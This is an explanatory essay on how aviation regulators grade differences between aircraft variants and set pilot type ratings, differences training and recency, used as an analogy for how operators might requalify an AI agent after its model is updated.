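# Aircraft type ratings and differences training as a model for requalifying updated AI agents

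## How pilots are qualified, and what requalifying an AI agent would mean

A type rating is an endorsement on a pilot's licence that allows the holder to fly one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. Airlines often operate several versions of a type, and a pilot qualified on one version can move to another by taking differences training, a course that covers only what differs between the two. A regulator decides how short that course may be. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Its operators face a comparable decision whenever a developer updates the model. They relaxed their supervision of the old version because it had worked reliably, and they have to decide how much testing the new version needs before they relax supervision again.

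Regulators wrote the aviation rules for people and aircraft, so the comparison with AI agents is an analogy that could fail in several places. Judging it requires fairly exact knowledge of the rules. Most of the rules described here come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and European rules are included where they add something.

### The design, the pilot and recent practice

A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Under *Type certificate* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations that the FAA records the design as meeting. One certificate can cover several versions of an aircraft. The FAA gives the Boeing 737-100, 737-200, 737-300 and 737-400 as an example of one basic model with one certificate. Such versions are called variants, and they may share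 a type rating despite their differences.

The certificate does not give anyone permission to fly the aircraft. For that, a pilot may need a type rating, which the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) defines as a one-time, permanent endorsement showing that the pilot has completed the required training and testing. Many small aircraft don't require one, but under *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot in command must hold one for any large aircraft, any turbojet, any powered-lift aircraft (one that can take off vertically and then cruise on a wing) and any other aircraft that the FAA specifies. Singer, in *Mentor Matters*, puts the threshold for "large" at a maximum takeoff weight of 12,500 pounds, so a pilot also needs a type rating for the propeller-driven Douglas DC-3.

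The endorsement never expires, but a pilot can lose the right to use it. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type, or in a sufficiently capable simulator, within the preceding 90 days. Recent practice that keeps a qualification usable is called recency. The rule applies regardless of total experience, so a captain with 10,000 hours on the 737 who last landed one 91 days ago is not allowed to fly passengers in it.

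Regaining recency takes more than keeping it. The lapsed pilot makes three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, an experienced pilot who assesses others. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, an instrument landing approach to the lowest authorised minimum, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, but may require further manoeuvres first.

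Captains must also pass regular proficiency checks, whether or not they have been flying. The 2019 text reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks* requires a check in the type within the preceding 12 calendar months, and either another check or an approved simulator course within the preceding six. So even after a pilot earns a type rating, the airline must keep collecting evidence that the pilot still meets the standard.

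### A first type rating

The FAA sorts airliners into two groups, propeller-driven and turbojet. A pilot who has never served in the same capacity on another aircraft in the group must take what *Training Program* in the Code of Federal Regulations calls initial training. A pilot who has flown only turboprops for a regional airline would need this training to fly the 737-300 for a larger US carrier. For turbojets, it includes at least 120 programmed hours of ground instruction, or 110 for a pilot who has already completed the certification course for airline transport pilots. The FAA can approve fewer hours if the airline justifies the reduction.

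Part of the ground course applies to any airliner and covers meteorology, air traffic control, navigation aids, and weight and balance calculations. The rest is specific to the aircraft type and covers a general description of the aircraft, its engines, flight controls, electrical and hydraulic systems, operating limits, and every normal and emergency procedure. Pilots then do flight training, much of it in simulators, and take a check.

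The check matters more than the training hours. Pilots need not complete the programmed hours of flight training if they progress well, their instructor or check pilot recommends them for the check, and they pass it. If the FAA finds that 20 percent of these early checks at one training base over the previous six months ended in failure, the airline may not give them there until the training has improved. The checks therefore provide evidence about each pilot and, through the failure rate across many pilots, about the course.

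European rules are broadly similar. *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires a course at an approved training organisation, a written examination of at least 100 multiple-choice questions for aircraft that need more than one pilot, and a skill test within six months of starting the course.

After the new 737 pilot passes, US airline rules also require them to fly 100 hours in airline service within 120 days to consolidate what the course taught.

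### Moving to a variant

A few years later, the airline wants the same pilot to fly the 737-400. Whether the existing rating covers it depends on what "type" means. Under 14 CFR 1.1 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a type is a set of aircraft similar in design when the term is used for aircraft certification, but for pilots' ratings it is a specific make and basic model, "including modifications thereto that do not change its handling or flight characteristics".

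The definition of aircraft type used for pilots therefore depends on how the aircraft flies, not on how many parts the manufacturer altered. The FAA describes handling characteristics as how an aircraft responds, in rate and magnitude, to the pilot's control inputs, and flight characteristics as the aerodynamic or performance behaviour that a pilot can perceive. A modest change to the control surfaces might therefore change the type, even though an extensive rebuild of the cabin does not.

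In practice, the FAA assigns aircraft under one type certificate the same type rating if the training differences between them do not exceed the fourth of five levels. To evaluate this, the agency's Flight Standardization Board (FSB) compares a new or modified aircraft, called the candidate aircraft, with a reference aircraft, called the base aircraft.

A pilot may still need training to move between aircraft that share a type rating. Differences training is required for crew who have qualified and served on a particular type, when the FAA finds it necessary before they serve in the same capacity on a particular variation of it. The required content of this training is the part of the system that matters most for the comparison with AI. *Differences training and related aircraft differences training*, in the Code of Federal Regulations at 14 CFR 121.418(a), starts from initial training rather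 than from a list of differences. The course must include each appropriate ground subject required for initial training on the aircraft, and each appropriate manoeuvre and procedure from initial flight training, except those the FAA finds unnecessary. The FAA also determines how many hours the course needs.

The regulator therefore starts with the full initial course and removes the lessons it finds unnecessary. If the 737-400 has the same hydraulic system as the 737-300, the FAA can remove the hydraulics lesson, but the lesson stays in if nobody has examined the hydraulics. A rule that started with an empty syllabus and added a lesson for each known difference could produce the same course if the regulator knew everything about both aircraft. When the regulator knows less than that, starting from the full course results in more training, because lessons on unexamined systems stay in.

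However, this default applies only after the FAA has found that differences training is necessary. That is a separate finding under the airline training rules, which require an airline to provide the training if the FAA judges that differences between its aircraft of one type call for it. If a variation never prompts this finding, the full list of subjects never applies to it. The protection therefore starts one step later than 121.418(a) alone suggests, and both findings depend on the quality of the regulator's information about the aircraft.

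EASA has two kinds of training for pilots moving to a variant. Differences training requires new knowledge and practice on a training device or in the aircraft, while familiarisation training requires only new knowledge. A pilot who has not flown an airliner variant within two years of the differences training must take further differences training or pass a proficiency check in that variant.

### Moving to a different type

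If the pilot then moves from the 737 to the Boeing 747-400, they need a new type rating. Because they have already served on a turbojet, the FAA's airline rules require transition training, which is much like initial training. In ground school, the pilot again studies the full set of aircraft-specific subjects, from the general description to the approved flight manual. The general instruction still covers the airline's own procedures, the weather hazards on its routes and crew coordination, but omits the basic lessons on meteorology, air traffic control and navigation aids. The rules set minimum hours of ground instruction only for initial training.

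Similarly, under a more general provision, a pilot who has satisfactorily completed a subject that applies to more than one aircraft need not repeat it for the next one, except in recurrent training. The pilot carries over knowledge that did not depend on the old aircraft.

Landings in a 737 don't count toward the recent experience required to fly a 747, because the rule counts takeoffs and landings in the type the pilot is going to fly. The FAA can authorise exceptions for related aircraft, which are aircraft of the same make that it has found similar enough for training and experience on one to count toward another. Pilots can also qualify more quickly when moving between some types from the same manufacturer, through the FAA's common type ratings or what Airbus calls cross-crew qualification.

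### AI agents and the record that an update interrupts

An AI agent has two main parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained network that takes in information about a situation and produces the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, the tools it can call, its permissions and any memory kept between steps. A model with no tools can only produce text, but inside a scaffold it can search a company's files, run programs or send payments. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on both parts.

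Suppose a company uses an agent to repair faults in its billing software. At first, an engineer reads every change before it takes effect. After four months, the agent has made 900 changes and engineers have had to reverse three of them, so the company lets it install small changes without review, while engineers still review the large ones. This is earned autonomy, which means permission to act with less supervision based on a record of reliable work. A new 737 pilot follows a somewhat similar path, flying under instruction and then under assessment before flying without an instructor.

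Then the developer retires the model, and the company switches the agent to the successor model. The engineers don't change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. The company's internal pages still list the agent under the same name with 900 changes, but the new model made none of them, and the version that earned the autonomy is no longer running.

The new model can be worse at some of the tasks the company approved the agent for, even though it may well be better on average. The company therefore needs to know about regressions, which are things the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A change to the scaffold can raise the same problem even if the model stays the same. For example, if the company gives the agent access to customers' payment details, the 900 earlier changes provide no evidence about how it will handle those details.

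The company could leave the permissions as they were, but that assumes the new version behaves like the old one in every respect that mattered. It could instead withdraw them all and have engineers read several hundred more changes. This would be safer, but the company would have to start over at every update, and developers update models often. With frequent enough updates, the agent might never get back to working unsupervised.

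Delta requalification would be a middle course, in which an updated agent regains its earned autonomy by passing tests of what changed instead of repeating the whole qualification. The FAA's airline rules already use "requalification training" to mean training for pilots who have become unqualified by missing their recurrent training or a proficiency check. Those pilots need it even if their aircraft hasn't changed, whereas an updated agent may have been working until the update. The agent's closer counterpart in the rules is a pilot moving from the 737-300 to the 737-400, though that pilot keeps the memory and habits of every earlier flight.

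If the company copied the default in 121.418(a), it would start with the agent's whole original qualification, including the tests and the supervised work, rather than with a list of what it believes the update changed. It would remove only the parts that somebody had good grounds to call unnecessary for the new version. It would still have to determine how much it could safely remove and who would know enough about the update to decide.

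## The five difference levels and the tests that assign them

When the Flight Standardization Board compares a candidate aircraft with a base aircraft, it assigns a grade from A to E to each difference that matters to pilots. The FAA explains the grades and the tests that determine them in the advisory circular *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations*. The agency issued the current version on 11 September 2025 to replace one from 2013, but the method dates from May 1991, according to the FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007).

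The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another way of complying with the regulations. FAA inspectors still use the board's findings as the standard when they review and approve an airline's training.

### What each level requires

A level is a minimum standard of training or checking. The board uses levels to specify what a pilot who already flies the base aircraft must do to fly the candidate aircraft safely. A difference gets no level if it affects neither flight safety nor the knowledge, skills or abilities the pilot needs.

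| Level | Training | Checking | Conditions for training at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-instruction, such as a revised manual page or a bulletin | None at the time of training; later recurrent checks should include the item | The crew already understands the feature from the base aircraft, or the difference is self-evident once someone points it out. Procedures change little or not at all, and forgetting the information has no effect on safety |
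| B | Aided instruction, such as a lecture, a video or a computer tutorial | An oral or written exam, or a self-test in a tutorial | The systems work in similar ways, but the crew must understand the difference and the issue needs emphasis |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces aircraft systems, such as a cockpit procedures trainer | A check of particular systems or tasks on such a device | The pilot must master an individual system, procedure or task, and knowledge alone is not enough |
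| D | Practice on a device that can simulate flight manoeuvres in real time | A partial proficiency check on such a device, covering the relevant differences | The pilot must combine several related skills, but does not need a full transition course |
| E | A high-fidelity full flight simulator or the aircraft | Normally a full proficiency check in the simulator or the aircraft | Whole tasks differ significantly, usually because the aircraft handle differently |

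At Level A, the FAA assumes that a pilot who receives the information will understand and comply with it. One FAA example is an engine mount that damps vibration differently. The pilot should expect more vibration in the descent, but forgetting this is not dangerous. A radio panel in a new position also qualifies, since the pilot can see where it is.

Level B is for differences that need explaining. In its 2007 notice, the FAA gave the hydraulic systems of the Boeing 757-200 and 767-200 as an example, because a computer-based course could teach pilots the difference. Differences that also require practice belong at Level C or above. A new flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, might be Level C because the pilot can practise entering a route on a ground trainer without simulating a flight.

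Level D applies when practising each skill separately would not be enough. The 2007 notice put the 767-400's displays and switch positions at this level relative to the 767-200. Level D still permits a shared type rating, and the cover of a draft FAA *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 767 lists both aircraft under one.

Only Level E training can lead to a separate type rating, but it doesn't always. A head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, may require Level E training without a new rating. The difference levels are easy to confuse with the FAA's simulator levels, which run from A to D. Level E training, for example, requires a Level C or D full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

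The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the FAA, found the boundaries between the levels unclear. In its *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021), the committee objected that the FAA defined Levels A and B by the teaching method but Levels C and D by the training device. An appendix sketched a scale based on what the pilot has to learn: basic knowledge at Level A, complex knowledge at B, independent skills at C, interrelated skills at D and complex skills at E.

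ACT ARC also wanted the FAA to drop the condition that forgetting a Level A item must have no effect on safety. It argued that a new limit in the flight manual could be very important for safety and still be easy to learn by reading. The FAA kept the condition in 2025, along with the device requirements. The committee seems right that how hard an item is to learn is a separate question from how much harm forgetting it would cause. But if the FAA simply deleted the condition, a bulletin could announce a critical limit and pilots could then fly without anyone checking that they had read it.

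### Why training and checking have separate grades

The grading system already partly solves that problem. The board gives each difference two letters, the first for training and the second for checking. A grade of C/B means the pilot practises on a systems device and then takes a Level B check, such as an oral exam. The FAA lets the board set the two letters independently, so an important but simple limit could be graded A/B, meaning the pilot reads a bulletin and then takes an exam on it.

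The FAA doesn't explain at length why training and checking have separate letters, but the training letter reflects what it takes to learn something, and the checking letter reflects what it takes to find out whether the pilot has learned it. A pilot might need an hour on a trainer to get used to a new way of tuning the radios, while an examiner could confirm with a few minutes of questions that the pilot understands it.

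When the checking grade is low, the airline has to wait for evidence that its pilots know the difference. At Level A, the difference should come up in a later recurrent check, so pilots may fly the candidate aircraft for months before anyone tests them on that difference.

European regulators add a third letter for currency, which is the recent experience and recurrent training a pilot needs to stay competent on a particular difference. In EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Flight Crew* (2021), a grade such as C/B/D covers training, checking and currency. A pilot might maintain Level B currency by reviewing the airline's bulletins. Level C currency typically requires the pilot to have used the system within the past 90 days.

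The FAA used to assign letter levels to currency too but, as ACT ARC noted, removed them in an amendment to its 2013 circular. The board can still recommend how often pilots should practise a particular procedure.

### Who proposes the tests and who flies them

The company seeking approval, usually the manufacturer, first identifies the base and candidate aircraft, lists their differences and proposes a level for each. It also proposes which tests to run, on which aircraft or simulators, and how to interpret each possible result. The chair of the board must accept this plan before the evaluation starts, and must also accept any later change. This makes it harder for either side to reinterpret a bad result.

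The company's list of differences also influences what the board examines. In 2007, the FAA proposed putting more emphasis on documenting how two aircraft differ than on what they have in common. Applicants would show that the aircraft were similar by demonstrating an absence of differences. This saves a lot of paperwork when two aircraft share most of their systems, but an unnoticed difference looks the same on paper as an unchanged feature. The FAA's training rule may start from the full initial course, but the agency relies on this kind of evidence when deciding which lessons to remove.

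Under EASA's more systematic method, applicants build the list by working through a standard index of aircraft systems and comparing the design, functions and operation of each one. They also compare the two aircraft's general characteristics and how pilots fly them in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. Applicants can still get an entry wrong, but they are less likely to overlook an entire system.

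The board selects the test subjects, who are the pilots that take the tests. For a comparison between two aircraft, the subjects must have training and recent experience on the base aircraft but no training on the candidate. Some are FAA employees and others may come from the industry. For transport aeroplanes with 30 or more passenger seats, the subjects include pilots of varying experience from airlines that are expected to operate the aircraft. The FAA also considers what experience subjects should not have, since a pilot who already knows the candidate aircraft could make it look easier to fly than it is.

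The circular sets no minimum number of subjects, and the FAA and the applicant agree on one based on the scope of the project. A pass by a small group is limited evidence. If one qualified pilot in 20 would mishandle some feature of the candidate aircraft, a group of five randomly chosen pilots would have about a 77 percent chance of including no such pilot. The tests are therefore better at detecting problems that most pilots would have than problems that only a few would have.

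### T1 and T2: flying the candidate aircraft without training

The tests are numbered T1 to T6, and the board runs only those it needs. T1 is for aircraft that the applicant expects to differ by no more than Level B. Each pilot first takes a flight check in the base aircraft or its simulator to show how well they normally perform, then a check in the candidate aircraft or its simulator that concentrates on the differences.

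If the subjects pass T1, the board assigns Level A or B. If they fail, the board cannot assign either level unless it agrees to a retest. The applicant generally must go on to T2 and T3, but it may keep credit for the items the subjects passed. An applicant that expects larger differences can skip T1 if it accepts that requirements up to Level D may apply.

T2 compares how the two aircraft handle. The subjects fly selected manoeuvres from a pilot's qualification check, including some with simulated failures, first in the base aircraft and then in the candidate. Either part can take place in a full flight simulator, although the FAA prefers the actual aircraft for the candidate part. The board assesses whether the subjects meet the usual standard and how much harder they find the manoeuvres in the candidate.

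The subjects do all this without any training on the candidate aircraft, because T2 measures how far their existing skill carries over. With enough practice, pilots might fly even a very different aircraft well. Similarly, if a company rewrote an AI agent's instructions to suit an updated model before running any tests, it would learn how well the adjusted agent performed, but not how much difference the update had made.

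The applicant provides a safety pilot to fly with each subject. This pilot may set up systems, run checklists, make the normal callouts and sort out procedural problems, but may not help with anything that affects handling. EASA explicitly rules out coaching. Without the safety pilot's help, a subject who can't find the right button might fly badly for reasons unrelated to handling, which would spoil the comparison.

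If the subjects pass T2, the board can consider levels up to D and moves on to T3. If they fail, the board assigns Level E, and the FAA issues a separate type rating. The next step is T5, the test for a full type rating course. A failure means that the aircraft either handle very differently in a critical phase of flight, such as takeoff or landing, or have enough smaller handling differences to warrant training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

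Even after a failed T2, the two aircraft may have a lot in common, and the manufacturer can use the test data to argue for a shorter course for pilots who already fly the base aircraft.

### T3: training, a check and realistic flying

T3 evaluates the proposed differences training. Subjects complete the training and then take a check in a full flight simulator or the candidate aircraft. The board may agree to a full proficiency check, a partial one, or a check of particular systems.

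The subjects then fly as they would in airline service, with typical weather, routes, airports and air traffic control. The FAA calls this line-oriented flying. The board may include equipment faults that an airline is allowed to leave unrepaired temporarily, and it looks for the effects of pilot errors that the differences might cause. The FAA adds this phase because a check only samples a pilot's knowledge and skills in a limited and highly structured setting.

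A pilot taking a check knows that something is about to go wrong and has often practised the likely failures. In airline service, the same failure may happen while the pilot is rerouting around a storm and talking to a controller, so part of the difficulty is noticing it. When the board chooses scenarios, it considers how likely a failure is, what could follow from it, and how soon the pilots would discover and correct it.

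The FAA isn't entirely consistent about whether T3 always includes line-oriented flying. It defines this phase as something the board uses at its discretion, but elsewhere calls it an integral part of T3 that subjects must complete before the board first assigns levels. EASA leaves the decision to the regulator.

If subjects pass T3, the board sets the difference levels and accepts the proposed training. If they fail because the training was poor, the applicant can revise it and repeat T3 with different subjects, since the original group would bring what it learned from the first course and the failed test. If the failures suggest that even Level D methods are inadequate, or that pilots need something close to a full course, the board may assign Level E.

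The board may also attribute a subject's failure to an unusually poor personal performance rather than to the training. This is reasonable in principle, since good pilots sometimes perform badly, but with only a few subjects, setting aside one failure could change the result.

### T4, T5 and T6

An applicant uses T4 to ask the board to relax its currency recommendations, for example because a simulator has become available since the board issued its report. If the test shows that the less demanding schedule is equally safe, the board accepts it. Otherwise, the existing recommendations stay in force.

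T5 is for an aircraft that needs its own type rating, either because the applicant never sought credit for similarities or because subjects failed T2 or T3. The subjects take the proposed course, then a full proficiency check and, where applicable, line-oriented flying. Passing validates the course. If subjects fail, the applicant must change the training or checking. If the aircraft moved to T5 because subjects failed T3 at Level D, they may not have to repeat the elements they passed.

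T6 tests whether takeoffs and landings in one aircraft can count toward recency in another. The subjects first refresh their skills in the base aircraft. Then, with no training in the candidate aircraft, they make at least three takeoffs and landings in it without the autopilot. The applicant must account for the aircraft's weight, centre of gravity and crosswinds when designing the test. A pass supports full or partial credit, but the board cannot support the credit after a fail.

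### Why a failure does not lead back to a lower level

An applicant that fails a test generally cannot then seek a lower level. After failing T3 at Level C, it can change the system, the operating procedures or the training, and try again for Level C or D. After a failure at Level D, it can try again for D or end up at E, but it cannot go back to C. It also cannot go back to Level C or D after failing T5.

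This prevents a manufacturer from asking for an even shorter course after a failure. The manufacturer can try again at the same level if it changes something first and the board agrees to the retest, though a second group of subjects might still do better by chance.

The FAA allows a new proposal at a lower level if the technology changes, the manufacturer redesigns the aircraft, or training methods or devices improve significantly. For example, a manufacturer that replaced an awkward control could submit a new proposal based on the replacement.

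### When analysis replaces a flight test

Many changes are evaluated without a flight test. The board can determine the type rating by analysis, meaning a review of documents and existing data, if the changes don't affect how the aircraft handles, don't significantly change how pilots operate its systems or follow procedures, and can be dealt with through Level A or B training.

The FAA's examples include new maximum weights, a higher passenger limit, minor avionics upgrades and the conversion of a passenger aircraft to carry cargo. A new engine type or a change in thrust can also qualify if it doesn't require significant design changes to the flight controls. Analysis makes sense for most of these, because it would be wasteful to test a group of pilots in flight just to show that they can handle an aircraft with more cabin seats.

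The chair of the board can also allow analysis to replace the flying in T2. The FAA expects it to be obvious in most cases that a change doesn't affect handling. If it isn't, the board obtains data from the FAA's certification engineers or from the applicant's flight tests. EASA also allows analysis to replace T2 when the changes don't affect handling, and to replace T1 and T3 for differences at Level A or B.

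The board has to judge whether a change affects handling before it has seen an independent group of pilots fly the aircraft. The applicant supplies much of the evidence and has a commercial interest in a low difference level, because airlines prefer aircraft that require less training. If that evidence omits a handling change, the test most likely to expose it may not take place.

### From individual differences to a grade for the pair

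The board records its results in difference tables, one for design and one for manoeuvres. The FAA's circular includes samples of both, which use placeholder aircraft and entries but show how the grading works.

| Item | Difference | What it changes for the pilot | Training/checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight director | Bars start at 12° on one aircraft and 8° on the other | Neither flying nor procedures | A/A |
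| Audio | The aircraft has a different audio system | Procedures | B/A |
| Radios | Pilots tune the radios through a radio management unit | Procedures | C/A |
| Engine indications | Either radio management unit can show engine readings | Procedures | C/C |
| Preflight inspection | Pilots also inspect a tailskid | Procedures | A/A |
| Takeoff: autothrottles | Pilots may use autothrottles | Procedures | C/C |
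| Takeoff: flaps | Pilots may not take off with flap setting 1 | Neither flying nor procedures | A/A |
| Abnormal situations | An optional alert warns of autopilot saturation | Procedures | B/B |
| All phases of flight | The speedbrake has variable positions | How the aircraft flies, and procedures | D/D |

The flight director's bars show the pilot what attitude to fly. On one aircraft, the bars start at a different angle after the pilot selects takeoff or go-around mode. The pilot follows them as before, so a note in the manual is enough and the grade is A/A.

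By contrast, the pilot has to practise tuning the radios through a new unit. This difference is graded C for training but A for checking, so the pilot can start flying without a separate check on the unit. The engine readings on the same unit are graded C for both training and checking. A cockpit procedures trainer or part-task trainer is sufficient for the training, but the check requires a more capable Level 5 flight training device.

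The variable speedbrake is the only item that changes how the aircraft flies. A speedbrake raises panels on the wing to increase drag, and a variable one has several positions. The aircraft's response depends on the position, which the pilot has to manage along with speed, height and everything else. Practising the lever movements at a desk wouldn't teach that, so the grade is D/D.

The flap entry illustrates ACT ARC's complaint about Level A. The difference is easy to learn, since the pilot only has to remember not to take off with that flap setting, but forgetting it would probably affect safety. The entry would fit Level A better if something in the cockpit, such as a placard, made the restriction obvious, but the sample doesn't mention one.

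The board grades the aircraft as a pair by taking the highest training level and the highest checking level in the tables. If difference *i* has training level *t<sub>i</sub>* and checking level *c<sub>i</sub>*, the grade for the pair is max(*t<sub>i</sub>*)/max(*c<sub>i</sub>*). The design differences alone would give C/C, as would all eight items other than the speedbrake. The speedbrake raises the grade to D/D.

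Using the highest level prevents many trivial differences from diluting a serious one, as they would in an average. But it ignores the number of differences, so 50 Level A differences still produce a grade of A, even if nobody could remember all 50 bulletins. The FAA therefore also asks the board to consider the combined effect of the differences. This safeguard depends heavily on which base aircraft the applicant chose.

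The resulting grades go into a table of master difference requirements, which specifies the minimum training and checking for each pair of aircraft. Every pair has two entries, one for each direction. In the FAA's sample, the requirement is C/B for a pilot moving from aircraft YYY to aircraft ZZZ and B/C for a pilot moving in the other direction.

The directions can differ because a pilot moving to an aircraft with an automatic system has to learn to operate it, while a pilot moving the other way has to do the work manually again and remember that the system is gone. A test in one direction is therefore weak evidence about the other. EASA normally treats a T3 result at Level C or D as valid only from the base aircraft to the candidate, unless the applicant tests both directions. It doesn't normally require two-way tests at Levels A and B. In the FAA's sample, one direction between XXX and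 ZZZ has a grade and the other is marked "not evaluated".

EASA's process is otherwise equivalent in most respects, with the same five levels, the same six tests and the same highest-item rule. Transport Canada also uses master and difference tables, and says its report *Boeing 787 (B-787)* is harmonised with the FAA and EASA as far as possible. The legal status of the results differs. Master difference tables between variants are mandatory for European airlines and training organisations, while the FAA's circular takes effect through the approval of each airline's training.

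### From the board's requirements to an airline's course

The master requirements cover aircraft models, but an airline trains pilots for the particular aircraft it owns. Two 737s of the same model may have different radios or displays because the airline bought one of them second-hand. The airline therefore writes operator difference requirements. It chooses a base aircraft, often the one its pilots qualified on first or the one it has most of, then lists how its other aircraft differ and how it will meet the board's minimum for each difference.

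The airline's FAA inspector, called the principal operations inspector, reviews the programme and approves it if it meets or exceeds the master requirements. For example, if the board has set Level C training for a new flight management system and the airline has no suitable desktop trainer, pilots can practise on the system in a full flight simulator instead. The airline can also show a video, but not in place of this practice.

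An airline may also modify an aircraft after the board has finished evaluating it. The principal operations inspector then decides whether the change affects knowledge, skills or abilities that matter to flight safety. If it does, the airline should describe the difference, analyse its effects and propose a training programme. If the inspector finds the proposal acceptable, he or she sends it to the FAA's Air Transportation Division, which informs the board's parent division. The board can accept the inspector's analysis, ask for more information, or require some or all of the tests.

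## How much credit carries over between related aircraft

Differences courses are short because regulators give pilots credit for what they already know, and the amount of credit varies widely between pairs of aircraft. A pilot who moves from the Airbus A320 to the longer A321 keeps the same type rating and takes a brief course. Moving to the much larger A330 requires a new rating, but an A320 pilot can earn it in about eight days. Some airlines then have the pilot fly both aircraft in the same month. A one-way move is simpler because the pilot doesn't have to maintain two sets of habits.

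### Same ratings, common ratings and new ratings

The A318, A319, A320 and A321 share one type certificate and one type rating. In a draft revision of its board's report on the family, the FAA sets Level B training and Level A checking for most moves between them. A pilot might watch a presentation about the doors and the engine displays, then fly the other aircraft without taking a check.

The A321neo XLR, a long-range version with an electrically controlled rudder, also requires a Level B check. The board evaluated it in October 2023 with four pilots, each with at least 2,017 hours on the A320 family. A group that small could easily miss a problem that only a few pilots would have, but the board also had Airbus's detailed tables of differences, so the grade doesn't depend on the four pilots alone.

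Two aircraft with different type certificates can have a common type rating. Examples are the Airbus A330 and the newer A350, and the Boeing 777 and 787. According to Airbus, A330 pilots can move to the A350 using laptop courses and ground trainers, with no mandatory full flight simulator sessions and no full type rating check.

American and European regulators record such pairs differently on pilots' licences. According to a white paper for IATA, the airlines' trade association, a manufacturer can put an aircraft through one joint evaluation for both agencies. If the evaluation rates the differences at Level D or below, EASA gives both aircraft a single licence endorsement, even if they have different type certificates. The FAA gives them the same rating only if they also share a type certificate. Otherwise it issues separate ratings and treats them as linked. A European A330 pilot who trains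 on the A350 therefore keeps one endorsement that covers both, while an American pilot adds a second rating.

At Level E, both agencies require a new rating. Airbus has a shortened course for this case, which it calls cross-crew qualification (CCQ), a name it first used in 1991 for an evaluation of the A320 and A340. Neither agency uses the term in its rules, and the FAA calls the same thing related aircraft differences training. The course can be short because the regulator can give credit for subjects the two aircraft have in common.

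Mixed fleet flying is a way of rostering pilots, not a kind of rating. The same pilot regularly flies two or more aircraft, and the airline takes whatever credit the regulator allows between them. The aircraft don't legally have to be similar. IATA's white paper gives the example of a pilot who flies an ATR turboprop one day and a Boeing 747 the next, which is allowed if the pilot separately meets every requirement for each. Few airlines did this on a large scale before the mid-1990s, because of safety concerns and because a second type at least doubled the recency requirements, training and checks.

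### What a short course contains

The detailed European rules for CCQ date from March 2004, when the Joint Aviation Authorities, the body that preceded EASA, evaluated Airbus's courses. EASA's *Transition from Operational Evaluation Board (OEB) Reports to Operational Suitability Data (OSD)* (2015) kept those rules in force. The evaluators accepted these plans:

| Move | Training/checking grade | Course | Simulator sessions before the test session | Supervised flights, then flights in a line check |
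|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 to A330 or A340 | E/E | 8 days | 3 | 4, then 2 |
| A330 or A340 to A320 | E/E | 7 days | 3 | 4, then 2 |
| A330 to A340 | E/E | 3 days | 1 | 2, then 2 |
| A340 to A330 | B/E | 2 days | None | 2, then 2 |

A line check is an assessment of a pilot during normal airline service. Airlines may need to add two supervised flights if the pilot is also new to something like ocean crossings.

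An A320 pilot moving to the A330 spends most of the first four days on computer lessons that cover only the differences between the two aircraft. The lesson on flight controls lasts 20 minutes, the one on engines 50 minutes and the one on the fuel system 70 minutes. Three simulator sessions follow. On the eighth day, the pilot takes a shortened skill test in the simulator and then practises landings there. If the airline lacks approval to do the landing practice in a simulator, the pilot must also make four landings in an actual A330.

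The exam at the end of the computer lessons covers every system on the new aircraft, just as it would after a full course. On the two-day course from the A340 to the A330, the pilot gets three hours of lessons and then a three-hour exam. This seems like a good safeguard, because whoever wrote the lessons may have missed a difference, and a full exam gives the airline another chance to find out that its pilots don't know about it. But the exam only tests knowledge. The skill test leaves out some items that the two aircraft have in common, so it relies on the same analysis of differences as the lessons.

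Pilots need more training to move from the A330 to the A340 than to move the other way, so the two courses differ. According to the analysis, a pilot moving from the four-engined A340 to the twin-engined A330 needs training no higher than Level B. The checking is still Level E, because European licensing rules require a skill test for any new rating. A pilot moving from the A330 to the A340 needs Level E training and an extra simulator session.

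All of this credit assumes that the pilot knows the old aircraft well. The European rules require at least three months and 150 hours on it, and the evaluators warned airlines to make sure pilots knew its systems very well, since the course would not cover them again. Under the FAA's draft, a pilot moving from the A330 to the A320 needs 300 hours of airline flying on the A330, unless the agency approves other experience. Pilots who have lost their recency on the old aircraft must regain it before the course starts.

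The FAA also gives credit after the course. It recommends at least two supervised flights in the A320, with the pilot flying one and monitoring the other. It then recommends 50 hours of airline flying within 90 days, instead of the usual 100 hours within 120 days, before the pilot starts alternating between the aircraft. European pilots typically fly only the new type for 50 hours or 20 flights before they begin to alternate.

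EASA made most of these rules mandatory in 2015, including those on entry requirements, skill tests, supervised flights and recency. It left the day-by-day course plans non-mandatory. Airlines can teach the material differently, but their pilots need the same experience beforehand and take the same kind of test afterwards.

According to IATA's white paper, credit between related aircraft saves 40 to 90 percent of the time needed for a full type rating course, but the paper uses Airbus's slides and gives no data behind the range. Airbus also claims that airlines with Airbus fleets can cut the cost of retraining pilots by two-thirds on average, from a typical $30,000 for each change of type. Both figures therefore come from Airbus, which has a commercial interest in them. *Prediction of Training Cost and Difficulty for Aircraft-Type Transition*, a modelling study, also found that similarity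 between aircraft makes transition training cheaper and easier, which supports the claim that there are savings but not the size of them.

### What pilots have to keep up afterwards

Without shared credit, a pilot who flies both the A320 and A330 would need three takeoffs and three landings in each aircraft every 90 days. With credit, the FAA's draft halves that to three takeoffs in either aircraft and three landings in total. The pilot must land each aircraft by hand at least once and may use the autopilot for the third landing. The pilot must also complete the procedures for one whole flight in each aircraft, from preflight checks to shutdown.

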